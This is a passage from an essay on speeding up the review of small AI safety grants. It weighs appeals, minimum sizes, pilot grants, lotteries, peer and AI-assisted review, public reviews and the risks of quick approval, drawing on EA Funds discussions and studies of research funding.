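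Another safeguard is to let applicants appeal. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes an economic model in which a funder does a cheap, unreliable check, tells the applicant the result, and investigates fully only if the applicant appeals. In the model, this is the best way to combine the two kinds of review, because applicants know how good their projects are and those with weak projects gain nothing by appealing. Real applicants are often overconfident, so a funder that offered free appeals might have to investigate nearly everyone it rejected.

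### Minimum sizes and standard categories

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which like the LTFF is part of EA Funds, supports the effective altruism movement. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), in *EA Infrastructure Fund*, reported 42 grants totaling $1.7 million. The managers kept the report short because writing about past grants took time away from making new ones. In December 2021, soon after the report, a commenter named Ozzie Gooen wondered whether some of the smallest grants, and the write-ups about them, were worth such senior people's time.

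Another commenter, Khorton, proposed either setting a minimum grant of $5,000 or approving smaller grants only in set categories, with a yes-or-no decision and a one-line report. Khorton also wanted applicants to bundle their requests. Someone who needs web hosting now will probably need a lawyer and then an accountant, and could ask for all three at once instead of coming back every few months.

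Michael Aird, one of the fund's managers, agreed about bundling, which the fund already encouraged on its application page by asking new projects to apply only every two to six months and established organizations once a year. But he wanted people to feel free to ask for $1,000 to $5,000, because sometimes a project needs no more than that, and sometimes a person should try something small before anyone pays for more. If the fund refused such requests, people with rich friends who knew their work could still get the money, but many others couldn't. Gooen came to agree that grants of this size were useful, and expected that the fund could find ways to make them less work to review if they became a nuisance.

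The list of grants suggests that a minimum would have saved little time. Only one of the 42 grants was below $5,000, and four were exactly $5,000. Those five totaled $23,900, or 1.4% of the money. The report doesn't give the number of tiny requests the managers rejected, so a minimum might have saved more time on those.

A minimum grant size makes more sense for some funders than for others. A $5,000 grant that takes two hours to review needs a return of 6.0 if an hour is worth $12,500, but only 1.7 at a fund where an hour is worth $1,750. Coefficient could reasonably refuse to consider such requests if a smaller fund will consider them. Publishing the minimum at least keeps applicants from wasting time on requests that are too small, although some will inflate their budgets to meet it.

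The one grant below $5,000 shows how a standard category could help. It was $3,900 for a community organizer whose laptop had broken, and the managers decided it ad hoc because it was urgent. They planned to write an equipment policy if they got more requests like it. Such a policy could set a maximum price and list the eligible jobs, and a junior employee could then approve each request in minutes. But categories only work for needs the funder has seen before. A request for three months to develop a new theory of agency would be hard to check against a list.

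The fund had partly done this for applications from people who organized local groups. Buck Shlegeris and an assistant manager, Emma Williamson, developed a common process for these applications, and Williamson then usually led the evaluations under his supervision. This saved senior managers time even if each review took just as long.

### Pilot grants and longer renewals

The fund also used small grants to help decide on larger ones. Two filmmakers asked for $80,000 to make about six short documentaries. Aird thought the project might do a lot of good, a lot of harm, or not much of either, so the fund gave them $25,000 to begin. Another applicant wanted more than $100,000 to set up a new organization. The fund paid $10,000 for preparatory work, half of it for legal fees, to help it and the applicant decide whether to go ahead.

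A pilot grant saves review time only if it avoids more review than it adds. Suppose a full investigation of the $80,000 request would take 20 hours. If the funder approves a pilot after four hours, and half the pilots do well enough to get a 10-hour review, it spends an average of nine hours per project. If every pilot leads to a full investigation, it spends 24 hours. Like any partial grant, a pilot may also be too small to let the applicant leave a job.

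Unlike a pilot, bundling saves a review by committing money to later steps before anyone knows how the early ones went. It suits routine expenses like Khorton's lawyer and accountant, but a pilot is better when the early work could change the funder's mind.

A funder can also find time for small grants by renewing its established grantees less often. If it makes 60 one-year renewals at 20 hours each, they take 1,200 hours, a full year of one reviewer's grantmaking time. With three-year renewals, it would handle about 20 a year and free 800 hours, enough for 200 four-hour reviews of small grants. However, it may take longer to notice when a grantee is doing badly. Unless the funder sets the 800 hours aside for small grants, its managers could also spend them looking for founders, as Coefficient's probably would.

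Fixed formulas can speed up renewals too, but they need clear instructions. According to the European AI Fund's *What we learned from our renewals process*, the fund offered grantees up to 30% more than their current grants, pro rata, but had problems partly because grantees calculated their current grants differently.

### Choosing at random

A commenter on lukeprog's post suggested that Coefficient set a bar and choose at random among the applicants above it, saying even that would be better than leaving millions in the bank. But a funder with plenty of money doesn't need a lottery among good projects. It could fund them all if it had the time to find out which ones they are.

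Lotteries after review make more sense for funders that are short of money. According to Kolarz (2026), in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, reviewers of scientific grants are good at spotting the very best and the substandard proposals, but their choices among the fairly good ones tend to be arbitrary. Drawing lots among the fairly good proposals spares a committee long arguments over tiny differences.

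A lottery doesn't remove all the arbitrariness, because someone still has to decide who enters it. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) examined review data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

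A lottery before review saves much more time. Freiraum, a German program for new ideas in higher education, tried this in 2023 and 2024. Luebber, Krach and colleagues studied the results in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025). In 2024, the program received 6,033 short descriptions of at most 1,500 characters. It drew 500 at random and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Of the 461 who did, 152 received grants of up to €400,000.

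Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in everyone's working time, 68% less than the €13.1 million it would have cost if people had submitted full proposals from the start. But the larger figure comes from a simulation based partly on how likely applicants said they were to have applied without a lottery. Most of the saving went to applicants, because a full proposal took an applicant and any collaborators about 72 hours, while each reviewer spent less than two hours on it. An AI safety funder with a short form and long investigations would save a larger share of its own time.

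The lottery eliminated about 11 out of 12 eligible applicants before anybody judged their ideas, which is its main drawback. If the best proposals are many times better than the average one, as *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* argues, losing most of them is a lot to give up to save time. Applicants were almost evenly split on whether they preferred this system, and only about a third thought it was fairer than a conventional one.

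A funder could compromise by reviewing the most promising short applications and drawing lots to decide which of the others to review. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model that leads to a similar rule. Applicants state how good their projects are, and the funder investigates only the strongest claim above a set threshold. If nobody claims to be above the threshold, the funder gives the grant to a random applicant without any review. The more a review costs, the more often the funder should use the lottery. But the model assumes that the funder has no other use for the money. A funder that can save the money for later should be much less willing to give it to a random applicant.

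### Help with the reading

A funder can also have trainees review small grants. Peter Slattery, another commenter on lukeprog's post, suggested that Coefficient let more people start by making very small grants and give larger budgets to those who do well. The funder gives up little by using trainees' time this way, because they couldn't have spent it on a $5 million grant. But experienced staff would have to supervise and assess the trainees, and Coefficient is short of managers too.

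Applicants can review one another's proposals. Kolarz reports that science funders who tried this got their reviews faster and saw remarkably little cheating. A funder can split the applicants into two groups and have each group judge the other, which removes the temptation to mark down rivals. Applicant review might work for 60 people with similar technical projects, but it would work less well in a round that mixes mathematicians with policy campaigners. Beginners may also fail to recognize a bad plan.

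Software can help with the first reading. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that an AI system ranked and described a pool of applications in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. On more than 200 past applications, it identified the ones that had won funding about as well as generalist reviewers did. That test measures agreement with past decisions, so a system could do well by copying the reviewers' biases, including any preference for familiar names. The system also doesn't replace the interviews and reference checks that take up much of the time in a longer review.

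Funders could also share their review work publicly. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 in which most of each application would be public and anyone could comment. The aim was to make all decisions within about a month. Grantees also had to post quarterly updates, according to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*. If five funders would each have spent three hours collecting the same facts about a $30,000 project, one good public review could save them 12 hours in total.

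Public reviews are likely to leave out some of the most useful information, though. Few reviewers will write under their own name that an applicant isn't up to the work, especially when the applicant's next employer can read it. Later reviewers may also copy the first confident comment, in which case five opinions would be little more informative than one. The platform could reduce this copying by collecting reviewers' scores before showing them the discussion.

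### Small grants with large risks

A small grant can do much more harm than losing the funder's money. With $20,000, a researcher could publish a technique that makes AI models more dangerous, or an inexperienced campaigner could annoy a legislator whose support other groups need. When deciding which grants to approve quickly, a funder should therefore consider what could go wrong as well as the amount. A reviewer can often assess the risks of funding a laptop or a training course in a few minutes, but not those of a political campaign.

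Stein-Perlman adds that a reviewer should consider why nobody else has funded a project. Other funders may have turned it down because of something they know about the applicant, so a funder that decides quickly will tend to fund projects that better-informed people rejected. He recommends asking the other funders, which takes a few minutes but only works if they are willing to answer.

If a funder approves requests of up to $10,000 after a brief review, some applicants who need $40,000 will split their request into four. Limiting how often people can apply would prevent the simplest version of this.

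Mistakes can also damage a funder's reputation. Even the $3,900 laptop grant led to a public discussion of how much a monitor should cost. Aird replied that ten such grants would have made up only about 2% of the round, so checking the prices wouldn't tell donors much about how good the fund was. He was right that the sums were small, but a critic can cite one silly grant without mentioning the other 41. Careful review doesn't fully prevent this. A commenter on lukeprog's post cited Coefficient's large grant to OpenAI as one that looks terrible in hindsight.

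### More and weaker applications

If reviewers make more mistakes when they work quickly, more people with weak projects have a reason to apply. Carnehl and colleagues explain this with a model in which researchers know how good their projects are, and applying takes effort. People with weak projects stay away when they expect accurate reviewers to reject them, but more of them apply when less accurate review or a lottery improves their chances.

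Suppose an application takes $500 worth of someone's time and the grant is worth $20,000 to them. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2.5%. A careful reviewer who funds 1% of weak projects will therefore deter people with weak projects from applying, but a hasty reviewer who funds 10% will attract them. Shorter forms and AI writing tools encourage even more weak applications by reducing the effort of applying.

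Still, a funder that cuts each review from 20 hours to four saves time overall unless applications increase at least fivefold. The risk is greater for a fund that cuts each review from two hours to one, because applications would only have to double to cancel out the time saved. Nobody seems to have measured how AI safety applicants respond to lighter review.

The model also assumes that people can judge their own projects. Newcomers to AI safety often can't, so a demanding process may discourage modest people with good ideas as well as people with bad ones.

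A funder can make rejected applicants wait before they reapply. The European Research Council makes some applicants it rejects at an early stage wait two years. In a model that Carnehl and colleagues describe, such a rule discourages people from submitting a weak project when they expect to have a better one later. But a two-year ban would be harsh on someone whose good project a reviewer rejected after 15 minutes. For small AI safety grants, a wait of a few months would probably deter repeat applications with less harm.

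### How good are quick decisions?

Evidence on quality is limited, even outside AI safety. *Assessing health research grant applications* notes that funders have little data for balancing the cost of assessment against the money they award. Freiraum's reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, but that doesn't show how the funded projects turned out.

The EA Infrastructure Fund approved 71% of the applications it considered seriously in mid-2021. Its managers worried that this was high and asked the executive director of EA Funds to do a quick spot check. He thought very few of the grants might be below the bar for funding. His assessment is mildly reassuring, but he ran the organization and was judging the plans rather than the results.

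Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* gives more detail on results. One small grant helped someone interview for a professorship, and that person now leads AI safety research at a university. Another grantee had planned to work on software for clinical trials but switched to AI safety. A third found the research harder than expected and returned the money. Grantees for six of the first 24 projects listed sent no new update.

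These reports show that small grants can lead to valuable work, including work that nobody planned. But most of the reports come from the grantees themselves, and without similar reports from rejected applicants, we can't tell whether the reviewers chose well. Scott Alexander, who runs the program, found it hard to judge one grant's effect even after seeing the finished paper.

A funder could test quick review by recording a quick decision on every small application, giving a random tenth of them a full review as well, and counting how often the full review changed the decision. With 200 applications a year, the 20 full reviews would take about 400 hours. That time would be worth $5 million at $12,500 an hour, but $700,000 at $1,750 an hour, the figure for a fund that makes only small grants. Such a fund is therefore the better place to try the test.
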